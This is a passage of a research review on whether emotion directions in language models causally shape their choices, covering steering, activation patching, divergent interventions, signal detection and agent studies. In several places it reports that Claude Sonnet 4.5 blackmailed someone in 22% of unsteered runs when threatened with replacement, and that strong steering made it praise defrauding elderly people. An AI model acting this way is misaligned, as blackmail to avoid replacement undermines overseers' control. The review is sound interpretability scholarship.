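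The text stayed the same throughout, so a fixed link from its emotion words to the answer cannot explain why the labels changed as appraisal theory predicts. The model's answer evidently responds to a direction associated with blame. However, removing the other appraisals from the "other-agency" vector does not remove anger, and people who blame someone else are usually angry, so the vector may work partly by adding anger directly. Tak and colleagues accept that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions. A useful next step would be to remove the emotion vectors from $z_a$ as well and check whether guilt still turns into anger.

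*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models rely on their emotion directions when nobody is adding to them. The researchers removed the space spanned by eight of these directions from one layer of two small Qwen2.5 models, which were judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing different directions can change an activation by very different amounts, so the researchers scaled each removal to match the size of a random one. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random directions in the 0.5B model, and by 1.10 points more in the 3B model. With film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

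These small effects suggest that the models judge tone mostly from something else. That could be the words themselves, or emotional information that attention had already copied to later tokens and that the intervention therefore did not remove. Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism unique to emotion.

### What remains of the cue view

A model can register that a text is emotional without an emotion word, so the simplest version of the cue view is wrong about what models represent. The results of tests that change a single digit are hard to explain even with versions that allow many cues. But wording still matters. Early layers respond to an emotion word even when the sentence negates it, and smaller models rely more on such words to tell emotions apart. In four of the six models Keeman tested, the activations also grouped more by text set than by emotion, though the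 sets differ in style too.

The cue view's claim about decisions is largely untested. A model could represent the pain of a crushed hand accurately and still give up a point only when the word "pain" appears, because its choice depends on the word rather than the representation. Keeman, Tak, Shu and their colleagues all measured which emotion a model names, and Khan and colleagues measured whether it calls a text positive or negative, but none of them gave the model a decision to make.

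The preference experiment on Sonnet 4.5 measured choices, and steering changed them for descriptions that name no emotion, such as helping someone defraud elderly people. So a signal can change a choice without depending on an emotion word in the prompt. But the experiment did not compare prompts that name a feeling with prompts that imply one.

The points game could make this comparison with four versions of the clause attached to option 3:

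| | Option 3 hurts | Option 3 does not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "pain" | "You will feel pain." | "You will feel no pain." |
| No emotion word | "A door will crush your hand." | "A door will brush your hand." |

The logit margin should differ only between the rows if only the word matters, and only between the columns if only the meaning matters. Both will probably matter to some extent, and patching could then show whether they affect the margin through the same pathway. If setting the emotion vector to its neutral value removed the whole effect of "crush" but only half the effect of "pain", the word "pain" would have a pathway of its own as well as one it shares with the implied injury. "Crush" could itself be a familiar warning, so another version could borrow from the Tylenol test and have the door press on the hand with a force of 5 or 5000 newtons.

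## Does an effect under intervention show what the model normally does?

Researchers change a model's activations to learn how it makes decisions without intervention, but this inference can fail. Splashing water in a driver's face can make him brake, but drivers do not usually brake for that reason. Similarly, adding an emotion vector could change a model's choice even if the model normally makes that choice without using the vector. Removing a signal that the model normally relies on could also leave its choice unchanged.

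### States the model does not reach on its own

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often interventions produce activations outside a model's natural range, and when this matters. Their simplest example is geometric. Suppose the values of two neurons on one kind of prompt fill a disc of radius 1 around their average, with one prompt at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1). Each value is ordinary by itself, but the two never occur together because (1, 1) is 1.41 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

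They also tested three methods used on language models. The first adds a difference of means to an activation, and the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a change of coordinates and swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

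Some of this divergence is harmless, so Grant and colleagues do not conclude that these methods are invalid. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $n$ with $Wn = 0$ does not change the result. Similarly, if later layers respond only to the sign of a valence signal, changing it from −3 to −1 makes no difference, even if −1 never normally occurs with the rest of the activation. Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim, since a change that does not affect the answer could still mislead someone studying the layers between the intervention and the output.

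Divergence is harmful when it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that stays inactive under natural activations of the relevant kind. The paper's example is a small three-unit network that assigns an input to class A if the units' total output is above zero. Class A could stand for pain prompts and class B for neutral ones. The last row of the table follows from the network's weights but is not in the paper.

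| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus difference of means | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus difference of means | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the difference of means turns both B cases into A, but through different units. In the first case, the effect comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, it comes from unit 1, which also produces the answer in one of the natural A cases. A researcher who recorded only the answers would count two successes and miss this difference.

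Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. That conclusion seems too strong. In both cases the nearest point is the plain average of the two A activations, and the network does not assign this average to A either. The check therefore removes both the effect that used an ordinary unit and the one that did not. The last row also shows why a class-mean swap, like the one Bianco and Shiller tried at layer 15, can fail even when a network separates the two classes perfectly.

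A divergent activation can also cause unexpected behavior only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the network with the altered activation gives the expected answer until a separate context value passes 0.75, then switches to a third answer. Without the intervention, it never switches at values below 1. A steered model could therefore pass every test in one setting and behave differently in another. The paper recommends reporting how far an intervention pushes activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

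It also proposes a partial fix for DAS, which is to train the mapping with a penalty for divergence. For each swap, one finds natural activations that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, and averages them to get $h_{CL}$. The penalty on the altered activation $\hat{h}$ is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without making the swaps less successful. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with a modified version of the penalty produced a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training, and over 99% of swaps succeeded with both methods. Mappings trained with the penalty also transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does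 not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

This fix does not apply directly to an emotion vector found by averaging, because there is no mapping to train. But researchers could apply the same idea as a check by comparing steered activations with activations from prompts that naturally express more of the emotion.

The preference experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably pushed activations well outside their natural range. Sofroniew and colleagues report activations of the "blissful" vector from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities. If these are cosine similarities, a measure they use elsewhere in the paper, then steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted the activation by almost nine times the width of that range, at several layers. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the model refused at a strength of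 0.1 and called the activity "delightful and heartwarming" at 0.3. At 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. The steered activations may therefore have held little information about the activity being compared. The blackmail test used a strength of 0.05, about the width of the natural range for "blissful", which is still a large change but a much more plausible one.

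### Waking a dormant route

A direction can also combine two parts of an activation, neither of which affects the model's output on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who demonstrated this in 2023.

Let the activation at some site be $h = (x, y)$. The first number, $x$, is 1 on pain prompts and 0 on neutral ones, but no later layer reads it. The second, $y$, is 0 on every prompt, but a later layer would add it to the margin if it changed. The margin is $m = z + y$, where $z$ comes from another part of the model that really does respond to the pain. Now take the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching only the projection onto $v$ from the pain run into the neutral run gives

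$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The value of $y$ is now 0.5, so the margin rises by 0.5. Ablating $v$ in the pain run gives $(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, -0.5)$, which lowers the margin by 0.5. The direction passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, although the model never uses this site to respond to pain.

Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake. The neutral run then has $(1, 0)$ at this site, and the margin does not move because $y$ is still 0. A researcher should therefore be suspicious when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the entire activation. Patching $x$ and $y$ separately would also help, since neither patch alone moves the margin.

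Methods that search for the most effective direction are especially vulnerable to this problem. Patching along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the $x$ axis moves the margin by $\cos\theta \sin\theta$, which is greatest at 45°, so such a search would settle on the misleading direction above. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, and patching along it correctly has no effect. The problem is therefore less of a concern for emotion vectors found by averaging than for directions trained to maximise an effect, like the one Tigges and colleagues trained on film reviews. Averaging can still mislead, since a difference of means activated the hidden unit in the three-unit network.

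Defenders of subspace patching can reasonably reply that the $x$ part does nothing by itself, so including it doesn't make a direction wrong. With thousands of dimensions, most directions probably include some unused part. Whether a part is dormant also depends on the prompts. If $y$ stays at 0 in the points game but rises when a user makes a threat, the patch acts through a real mechanism, though not the one that explains the points game. Finding no effect from patching the whole activation isn't conclusive either, because something else in the activation may push the margin the other way. The best way to settle the matter is to measure how much the direction's active part varies over a wide range of ordinary prompts.

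### Parallel routes and backups

Interventions can also miss an influence that is really there. Suppose two attention heads each produce a signal of 1 on pain prompts, and the margin depends on their sum only up to a limit:

$$m = \min(a + b,\ 1)$$

Removing either head leaves the margin at 1, and only removing both brings it down to 0.

A different model could give the same results. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0 on pain prompts, but $b$ switches on when $a$ is missing, so that $b = \max(1 - a, 0)$. To tell the two models apart, a researcher can remove $a$ while holding $b$ at its pre-intervention value.

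| Intervention on the pain run | Two active routes | One route and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $a$, hold $b$ fixed | 1 | 0 |

In the model with a backup, head $a$ produces the whole shift on every ordinary pain prompt, but removing it changes nothing because the backup takes over. Necessity is therefore a poor definition of what a model uses. Removing $a$ can also mislead in the opposite way, because it reveals a route through the backup that the model does not normally take.

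Testing every pair of heads is rarely practical, because the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs. Researchers can narrow the search by inserting each head's value from the pain run into the neutral run, one head at a time. If $a$ and $b$ are both active routes, either value would raise the margin to 1. If $b$ is a backup, only the value of $a$ would, because the value of $b$ in the pain run is 0. Researchers can then remove the heads found this way as a group.

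The results for Gemma do not settle whether it has backups. The margin fell by 0.063 when Bianco and Shiller removed the pleasure-minus-pain direction from all 16 heads in layer 14, and rose by 0.063 when they removed it from head 2 alone. Each change may be a single rounding step, and heads in later layers could compensate even if all of layer 14 stopped contributing.

### Subtracting a vector is not removing it

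In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22% of unsteered runs and in none after Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "desperate" vector. This does not establish that desperation was responsible for the 22%, because subtraction takes away a fixed amount regardless of how much was there. Removing the scenario's contribution would mean setting the projection onto that vector to its neutral average.

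Suppose the projection onto "desperate", measured in hundredths of the residual stream's average length, is 2 in a neutral version and 3 in the real one, so the threat to replace the assistant raises it by 1. Removing the threat's contribution would bring the projection back to 2. The experiment, at a strength of 0.05, instead subtracts 5, which leaves −2, or 4 below neutral.

Pushing an emotion below neutral seems to produce an opposite emotion. Multiplying the "desperate" vector by the output matrix lowers the logits of "pleased" and "enjoyed", so subtracting the vector raises them. The paper's appendix has clearer examples, in which the model continues a conversation as a man called David. When David's grandmother has just died, he says without steering that he feels lost without her, but with the "sad" vector subtracted he says he is really excited. When his wife has been unfaithful,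 he says with "angry" subtracted that he is very happy. A person who had merely stopped being sad or angry would not say these things.

Adding the "happy" vector also made blackmail less common. Subtracting "desperate" could therefore work by making the model's state more positive, even if desperation played no part in the original 22%. The subtraction would still help a developer prevent blackmail, but its effect would not explain why the unsteered model blackmails.

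To find out, researchers could hold the projection throughout each run at its average in matched scenarios where nobody is about to replace the assistant. This would need more runs than the subtraction test, because the effect might be smaller. If desperation accounted for half of the 22%, removing it would leave 11%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 175 runs in each condition.

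### Mappings that fit any explanation

A broader objection applies to methods that learn how to read a variable from an activation. DAS uses an invertible mapping $\mathcal{A}$ to convert activations into new coordinates, and a matrix $D$ to select the ones that are supposed to hold the variable. It then swaps these between a source and a destination run:

$$\hat{h} = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{dest}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

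The explanation scores well if it correctly predicts the model's answers after such swaps. According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear mapping can make any causal explanation fit a network.

One possible explanation is that a model computes how frightening an option is and avoids the option when that value is high. To test this, the mapping has to split each activation into a fear value and everything else. Swapping the fear value from the pain prompt into the neutral prompt creates a combination that no real prompt produces. A flexible enough mapping can convert this combination back into any activation not already assigned to another combination, including one that makes the model avoid the option, as the explanation predicts. But the same procedure would work if the variable were anger, or the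 presence of a word beginning with "p", so a perfect score does not favour any of these explanations over the others.

The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. Grant and colleagues consider only linear mappings, which cannot choose a separate activation for each invented combination. However, a linear mapping may miss an emotion that the model represents non-linearly, and it can still find a dormant route. Another reply is to compare the score with a control. Researchers could train the same kind of mapping on a false explanation, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and test all the mappings on new prompts. If the controls score just as well, the result reflects the mapping more than the model. Penalising unnatural activations should also help, since the objection depends on mapping invented combinations to convenient activations.

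This objection matters less for the emotion studies so far, because a vector averaged from stories is fixed before anyone tests it on a decision. Researchers can still choose the layer and the strength, but that gives them far less freedom than a learned non-linear mapping. The objection would be serious if someone fitted an "emotion variable" to the same decisions it was supposed to explain.

### Controls for emotion steering

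The most basic control is a set of random vectors of the same length. If an emotion vector were no different from 19 random ones, it would have the largest effect only 1 time in 20. But this test is easy to pass, because later layers may not respond much to most random directions. A harder control applies the same averaging method to prompts with shuffled labels, which gives a direction along which real activations vary. For a vector like "desperate", researchers should also test related concepts that are not emotions. For example, they could use stories about people who are in a hurry but not distressed to see whether urgency alone is enough to produce the effect.

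Vocabulary needs its own control because static word vectors did so well in *World Properties without World Models*. A control vector could come from neutral reports that mention arrest, debt and divorce. As a related check, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the steered model "What just happened?". It did not describe events from the stories, so the vectors probably don't insert whole plots, but they could still carry typical words.

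The table compares the controls in the main experiments of the two studies that measured choices.

| Control | Sofroniew and colleagues (Sonnet 4.5) | Bianco and Shiller (Gemma-2-9B-it) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison vectors | Other emotions | The output direction for "2" over "3" |
| Scale for strength | Average length of the residual stream | Fixed units, up to 200 either way |
| Donor activations | None, as the tests used steering | Averages over pain or pleasure prompts |
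| Dose-response curve | Yes, for preferences and behaviour | Yes, at 19 strengths |
| Variation shown | Standard errors, and a curve for each of seven coding problems | Mostly averages |
| New wording | Vectors from stories, tests on other tasks | Same prompts for finding and testing the direction |

The vectors for other emotions are a fairly demanding control. Their effects on blackmail differ, so it is unlikely that any large change to the activations would have produced the same result. The comparison with the output direction in Gemma only confirms that the steering code works.

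A dose-response curve is most informative about normal behavior if the effect changes with steering strength within the range that occurs naturally. In Gemma, steering strength at layer 15 correlated at 0.938 with the probability of "2" relative to "3", but the most extreme strengths have the most influence on such a correlation. The correlation with the probability of "2" among all tokens was only 0.198. The curves for Sonnet are more useful because they include small strengths and show where an effect reverses, as it did for anger.

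Confidence intervals should reflect the variation between prompts. Fifty runs of one blackmail scenario can give a precise rate for that scenario, but they do not show how the vector would affect another scenario. Averaging the runs within each scenario and then resampling the scenarios is better. Even then, seven coding problems are a small sample. Each Gemma correlation comes from 38 points, two for each of the 19 strengths, so it cannot include a separate reading for each of the 36 prompts.

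Neither study used matched donors, but the code experiments by Abdelsalam and colleagues show how this could be done. Each of their sets contains a consistent program and two conflicting versions, one with a changed comment or name and the other with changed code. An effect that appears with both conflicting versions is less likely to depend on particular words. An emotion study could do the same with the Tylenol prompt, making it dangerous in one version by raising the dose and in another by changing the drug. If inserting the "terrified" projection from either version into the safe prompt made the model less likely to help, and inserting projections from equally long, harmless edits did not, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the intervention itself.

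## Does the signal enter the choice or change something around it?

Suppose a researcher raises an emotion signal by a realistic amount and the model then gives up the extra point in the points game more often, while random vectors of the same length have no such effect. The signal could have changed the answer in several ways. The model might give the pain more weight against the points. It might misread the rules, refuse every offer, or become too confused to play. In a longer reply, the signal might change only the tone. The table gives a test for each possibility, to run with the steering still on.

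| What the signal may change | Test |
|---|---|
| How the model understands the options | Ask it what each option involves |
| How it values them | Raise the points for option 3 until the model accepts the pain |
| How readily it says yes | Reverse the question, so that "yes" means turning the option down |
| The tone of its answer | Compare the choices and ignore the rest of the reply |
| Its general competence | Add choices with an obvious right answer |

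### Whether the model still understands the options

In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a strength of 0.5. When they asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people at that strength, it left out the fraud, which looks like a change in what it understood the activity to be. At a lower strength, it called the fraud delightful, which looks more like a change in how it valued the activity.

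Some of the change in scores could therefore occur because the model compares the wrong activities, even if it values activities as it always does. The close match between the vectors' effects and their earlier correlations with preference does not rule this out, because a vector that makes the model read any activity as pleasant would also raise that activity's score.

In another test at the same strength, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue the words "He feels" without any information about the man. With the "angry" vector added, the model described clenched fists and bared teeth. With "calm", it described him leaning back with his hands behind his head. The unsteered model also invented details, including a slumped posture, so the vectors changed which details it made up.

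A better preference test would use steering strengths of 0.1 or less and include factual questions about the activities, such as who loses money in each. The researcher could then drop the pairs for which the steered model answers these questions incorrectly. If the preferences still shift, it becomes more likely that steering changed how the model values the activities.

Some changes in understanding are not errors, though. A frightened person may take a noise downstairs for a burglar and call the police. Fear has then influenced the decision by changing how the person interpreted the noise. The factual questions should therefore cover only what the prompt states outright.

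### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Suppose a model reads descriptions of harmful and safe options and answers "avoid" or "accept". A hit is an "avoid" for a harmful option, and a false alarm is an "avoid" for a safe one. The two measures are

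$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$
$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The sensitivity $d'$ is 0 if the model cannot tell harmful options from safe ones, and rises as the model gets better at telling them apart. The criterion $c$ is positive if the model is reluctant to answer "avoid" and negative if it answers "avoid" readily.

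The table shows an invented model before steering and after three possible effects of steering.

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Readier to say "avoid" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Better at telling them apart | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unable to tell them apart | 31% | 31% | 0 | 0.5 |

Accuracy can hide whether steering has made a model better at recognising harm or only more inclined to say "avoid". If half the options are harmful, the model is 67% accurate both before steering and after becoming more inclined to say "avoid". If 80% are harmful, the same change raises its accuracy from 57% to 77%, even though it is no better at recognising harm.

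A shift in $c$ doesn't show where in the model the change happened. Suppose the evidence of harm averages 0 for safe options and 1 for harmful ones, and the model answers "avoid" when that evidence exceeds 1. Lowering the threshold to 0 gives the same answers as keeping it at 1 and adding 1 to the evidence for every option. So $d'$ and $c$ are the same whether the model needs less evidence to avoid an option or represents every option as more harmful.

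A change in value can also shift the criterion. Someone who thinks missing a harmful option is worse than rejecting a safe one should say "avoid" on less evidence.

### Fear and damaged buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, applied these measures to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, as it inspected photographs of buildings taken after earthquakes. In the first stage, the model wrote a structured report on each building. In the second, it received this report with three similar cases and the relevant safety rules, and labelled the building Green, Yellow or Red (unsafe). Red was the correct label for 37 of the 65 test buildings. The unsteered model gave that label to only 10 of these and to none of the other 28.

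Zhou derived the fear direction from photographs of unrelated scenes, after screening out disasters, damaged buildings and similar content. The direction was the difference of means between frightening and neutral scenes. Steering added half of this difference, using directions from layers 22 to 24. Larger amounts made the model much worse at recognising emotions in photographs, so Zhou did not use them for the main test.

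The counts in the table follow from the rates Zhou reports. The last row shows the results without steering when the probability needed for a Red label is lowered until the model gives as many Red labels as it did with fear added.

| Change | Red buildings found (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
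| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector of equal length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lower cut-off, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Zhou concludes that fear shifted the criterion but did not improve discrimination. Zhou also warns that a gain in the usual accuracy measures would be partly automatic, because most of the test buildings were Red.

The shift in the criterion is large, but the apparent loss of sensitivity depends on a single answer. Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates, because the formulas give infinite values when a rate is 0 or 1. With the same correction, one false alarm would have lowered the unsteered model's $d'$ to 1.03, the same as with fear added, while its $c$ would still have been 1.11. With fear subtracted, the model never answers Red, so we can't tell from its labels whether it could distinguish Red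 buildings from the rest, and that value of $d'$ means very little.

Zhou also argues that steering is better than lowering the cut-off because it reduces discrimination less. Steering found three more Red buildings and raised three fewer false alarms, which is a small basis for recommending it.

The effect seems to depend on the vector's direction. The model found only one more Red building when steered with a happiness vector than when unsteered. Zhou tried only one random vector at the main strength, but five others at twice that strength raised the proportion of Red buildings found by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 62 for the fear vector. The model didn't work properly at any strength of the sadness vector tested, so the results can't show whether the effect is specific to fear or comes from unpleasantness in general.

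Zhou then steered each stage separately. When steered only while writing its reports, the model found 17 more Red buildings, compared with 18 more when steered in both stages. When steered only in the second stage, with the reports, similar cases and rules held fixed, it found one more. Fear therefore mainly changed what the model wrote about the photographs and hardly changed how it turned a report into a label.

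Some of the influence may come from a general change in how the model describes images. The average total damage rating rose by 1.55 when Zhou added the fear direction and by 1.29 when Zhou subtracted it, though the labels moved in opposite directions. Agreement on the type of construction fell to 27 of 65 buildings, although fear should not affect whether a building is described as brick or timber.

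Zhou describes the result as a shift in decision policy. That description fits the system as a whole, but the stage test suggests that most of the shift began before the decision. The second stage also has a conservative bias without steering. When the unsteered model received the correct reports, its $d'$ rose to 2.42 but its $c$ was still 0.91. Fear steering in that stage did little to change this bias.

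Zhou's results for individual neurons are also relevant to the studies that ask models to name emotions. Switching off 256 fear-selective neurons lowered the model's recognition of fear in photographs by 13 percentage points, but the model found only one more Red building. Components that help a model recognise an emotion may therefore have little to do with how that emotion affects its decisions.

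### Emotion in a prompt and emotion in the activations

Gambles make it easier to separate value from readiness, because the researcher controls the amounts and the odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used gambles along with other tests from psychology and economics. The researchers gave models an incidental emotion either by prompting them to pretend to feel it, usually with examples, or by adding a vector to their activations. They found the vector with a probe that separates emotional from neutral text. Most of the tests used Qwen3-4B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

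The first test was whether the models' choices followed four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, which requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. Both kinds of emotion made Qwen3 slightly less consistent, and stronger emotion had a larger effect. Some of the changes in later tests could therefore be a loss of competence. The baseline for these comparisons was a neutral model. A comparison with random vectors would help show how much of the loss was specific to emotion.

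For choices between a sure amount $S$ and a chance $p$ of winning $G$, they used this model:

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,w(p)\,u(G) - u(S)\,] + b\big)$$

Here $u$ is the value of an amount of money, $w$ is the weight given to a stated probability, and $\tau$ is how closely the choices follow the difference between the options. $b$ is the readiness to gamble regardless of the amounts, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

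One of their examples offers a sure \$5 or a 10% chance of \$100. The gamble is worth \$10 on average, so a model that maximises its expected winnings should take it. If a frightened model refuses, it may be treating the 10% chance as if it were less than 5%. Or it may value \$100 at less than ten times the value of \$5, which happens with $u(x) = x^\rho$ whenever $\rho$ is below 0.77. It may instead be biased against gambling, with $b$ below $-5\tau$.

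Testing the model on a range of gambles can separate these explanations, which a single refusal cannot do. If the signal distorts how the model judges the odds, its effect should disappear as $p$ approaches 100%. If it lowers the value the model places on large sums, the effect should depend on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. If it makes the model dislike gambling in general, it should change the choice mainly when the options are close in value.

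With no added emotion, Qwen3 switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff passed the sure amount. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled at any of the values tested. With an anger prompt, it gambled even when the average payoff was lower than the sure amount. Steering had smaller effects, and the model remained sensitive to the payoffs.

Both forms of fear lowered $\rho$ and distorted the weights given to probabilities, but Tak and colleagues estimated these quantities in separate analyses. If a model refuses nearly every gamble, distorted odds can account for its refusals in one analysis, and a low value for large prizes can account for them in another. The steered model's choices are more useful here because they still vary with the gamble.

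Gambles with losses raise the same issue. The model could win $G$ or lose $L$ with equal probability, and the researchers estimated the prize at which it was as likely to accept as to refuse:

$$G = \lambda L + k$$

The slope $\lambda$ measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and $k$ is the extra gain needed for the model to accept a gamble, however small the loss. Fear steering made $k$ positive. Tak and colleagues consider this consistent with greater sensitivity to losses, but it fits a general reluctance to gamble at least as well. With the fear prompt, the model refused every gamble, so the researchers could not estimate $\lambda$.

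Prompts moved choices in the direction reported in studies of people more often than steering did, but frequently too far. Steering had more graded but less reliable effects. In one exception, steering Qwen3 towards sadness made it less averse to unknown odds, as sadness can do in people, while a sad prompt made it slightly more averse.

Other results were less like human behavior. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients and sad people more, but steering towards either emotion made the model give more. This could come from something the two vectors share. In a test of patience, Qwen3-4B accepted less compensation for longer delays even without emotion, so it is hard to say what a human-like effect of emotion would be on that test.

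A model can also make a human-like choice by drawing on what it knows about people. Given a fear prompt and a choice between \$100 today and \$105 tomorrow, Qwen3-8B noted that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, reasoned that fear makes people want security, and took the \$100. The instruction affected the decision, but the written reasoning suggests that the model was working out how a frightened person would choose.

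With fear steering, the same model began its response with the question of which option was worse. It wrote that it was shaking and repeatedly lost track of the question. If such a model answers "B", a researcher who counts letters would record a preference for B, but the answer may mean that B is worse. This is a single trace, produced with a vector at the top of the strength range that Tak and colleagues recommend for that model, but it shows how a choice can change without a change in preference.

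### Effects over an agent's steps

An agent uses a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task, so an emotion signal can affect many decisions in a row. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, using a steering method called E-STEER. Their study is separate from the one that proposed lexical mediation. They controlled valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) on scales from −10 to 10.

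E-STEER uses a sparse autoencoder on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues gave the model the same tasks with different emotion labels and kept the features whose activity changed most and most consistently. To steer, they raise or lower these features and convert the change back into a direction in the model's activations:

$$d_i = f_{\text{dec}}(z + \delta_i u_i) - f_{\text{dec}}(z)$$

Here $z$ holds the feature activities, $u_i$ points along the features for one scale, $\delta_i$ is the size of the change, and $f_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder. Adding only the difference keeps the rest of the original activation, including anything the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

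As a control, Sun and colleagues repeated a logical reasoning test with random features. Performance across the valence settings varied by 34.1% of its average with the chosen features and 3.4% with random ones. Replacing only half of the chosen features reduced the variation to 6.6%. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters on that test, but they did not run the control on the safety or agent tasks.

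The best settings improved logical reasoning only modestly. When the model sampled its answers, accuracy rose from 57.5% at neutral valence to 60.7% at +3 and +6. As with EmotionPrompt, picking the best of several settings after seeing the results will tend to show some improvement. Accuracy on reasoning, coding and mathematics tended to fall towards both ends of each scale. Sun and colleagues link this to the finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. However, any large enough change to a model's activations, in either direction, could harm its performance.

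On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the measured risk fell by 52.7% at a valence of −3 and by 68.3% at a dominance of +6. But at high dominance the model also gave many generic replies saying that it could not answer. Signal detection needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because without them these figures cannot show whether the model became better at recognising harm or refused more requests of every kind.

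The agent had a planner, a decider that could reject plans and choose between answers, and an executor. Raising dominance improved the agent's overall success rate by up to 28.0% relative to neutral, compared with 16.7% for arousal and 16.0% for valence. The executor was the least affected, perhaps because it mostly ran tools.

The decider asked for new plans 46.0% less often at an arousal of +3 than at neutral. It may have become less likely to reject plans of the same quality, or it may have received better plans. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving every version of the decider the same set of good and bad plans and calculating $d'$ and $c$ for its rejections.

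Sun and colleagues say that emotional biases accumulate along an agent's chain of decisions. The agent's success varied across the valence settings by 145% of its average, compared with 71% when the model answered objective questions directly. But the tasks were different, and small failures add up in any long task. An agent that needs ten steps to succeed finishes 60% of its tasks if each step works 95% of the time, but only 35% if each works 90% of the time, even if its emotional bias doesn't grow from one step to the next.

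They report no test that steers a single step. Steering only the first step would show whether a later decision still differs after the steering stops. Repeating this with each of the other steps would show which ones matter most, much as Zhou did with the two stages of building inspection.

### Influence without reorganisation

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argue that a state does not count as an emotion just because it actually influences a decision. In their view, emotions both interpret a situation, for example as threatening or unfair, and reorganise how a person responds to it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. These changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour, and Goldenberg and Gross treat them as part of the emotion.

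They accept Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors as partial evidence of interpretation, since the vectors respond to the situation in a conversation. But they see no evidence of reorganisation. They argue that each pass through the model has the same fixed structure, and that an emotion vector changes the output in the same way as any other information in the prompt.

This objection does not depend on biology or conscious feeling. Goldenberg and Gross compare a language model with a group facing a common threat. No single body contains the group's fear, but while the threat lasts, its members may all attend to it and decide faster. Goldenberg and Gross would count it as similar evidence if a model's emotion signals produced lasting changes in its attention, its processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses.

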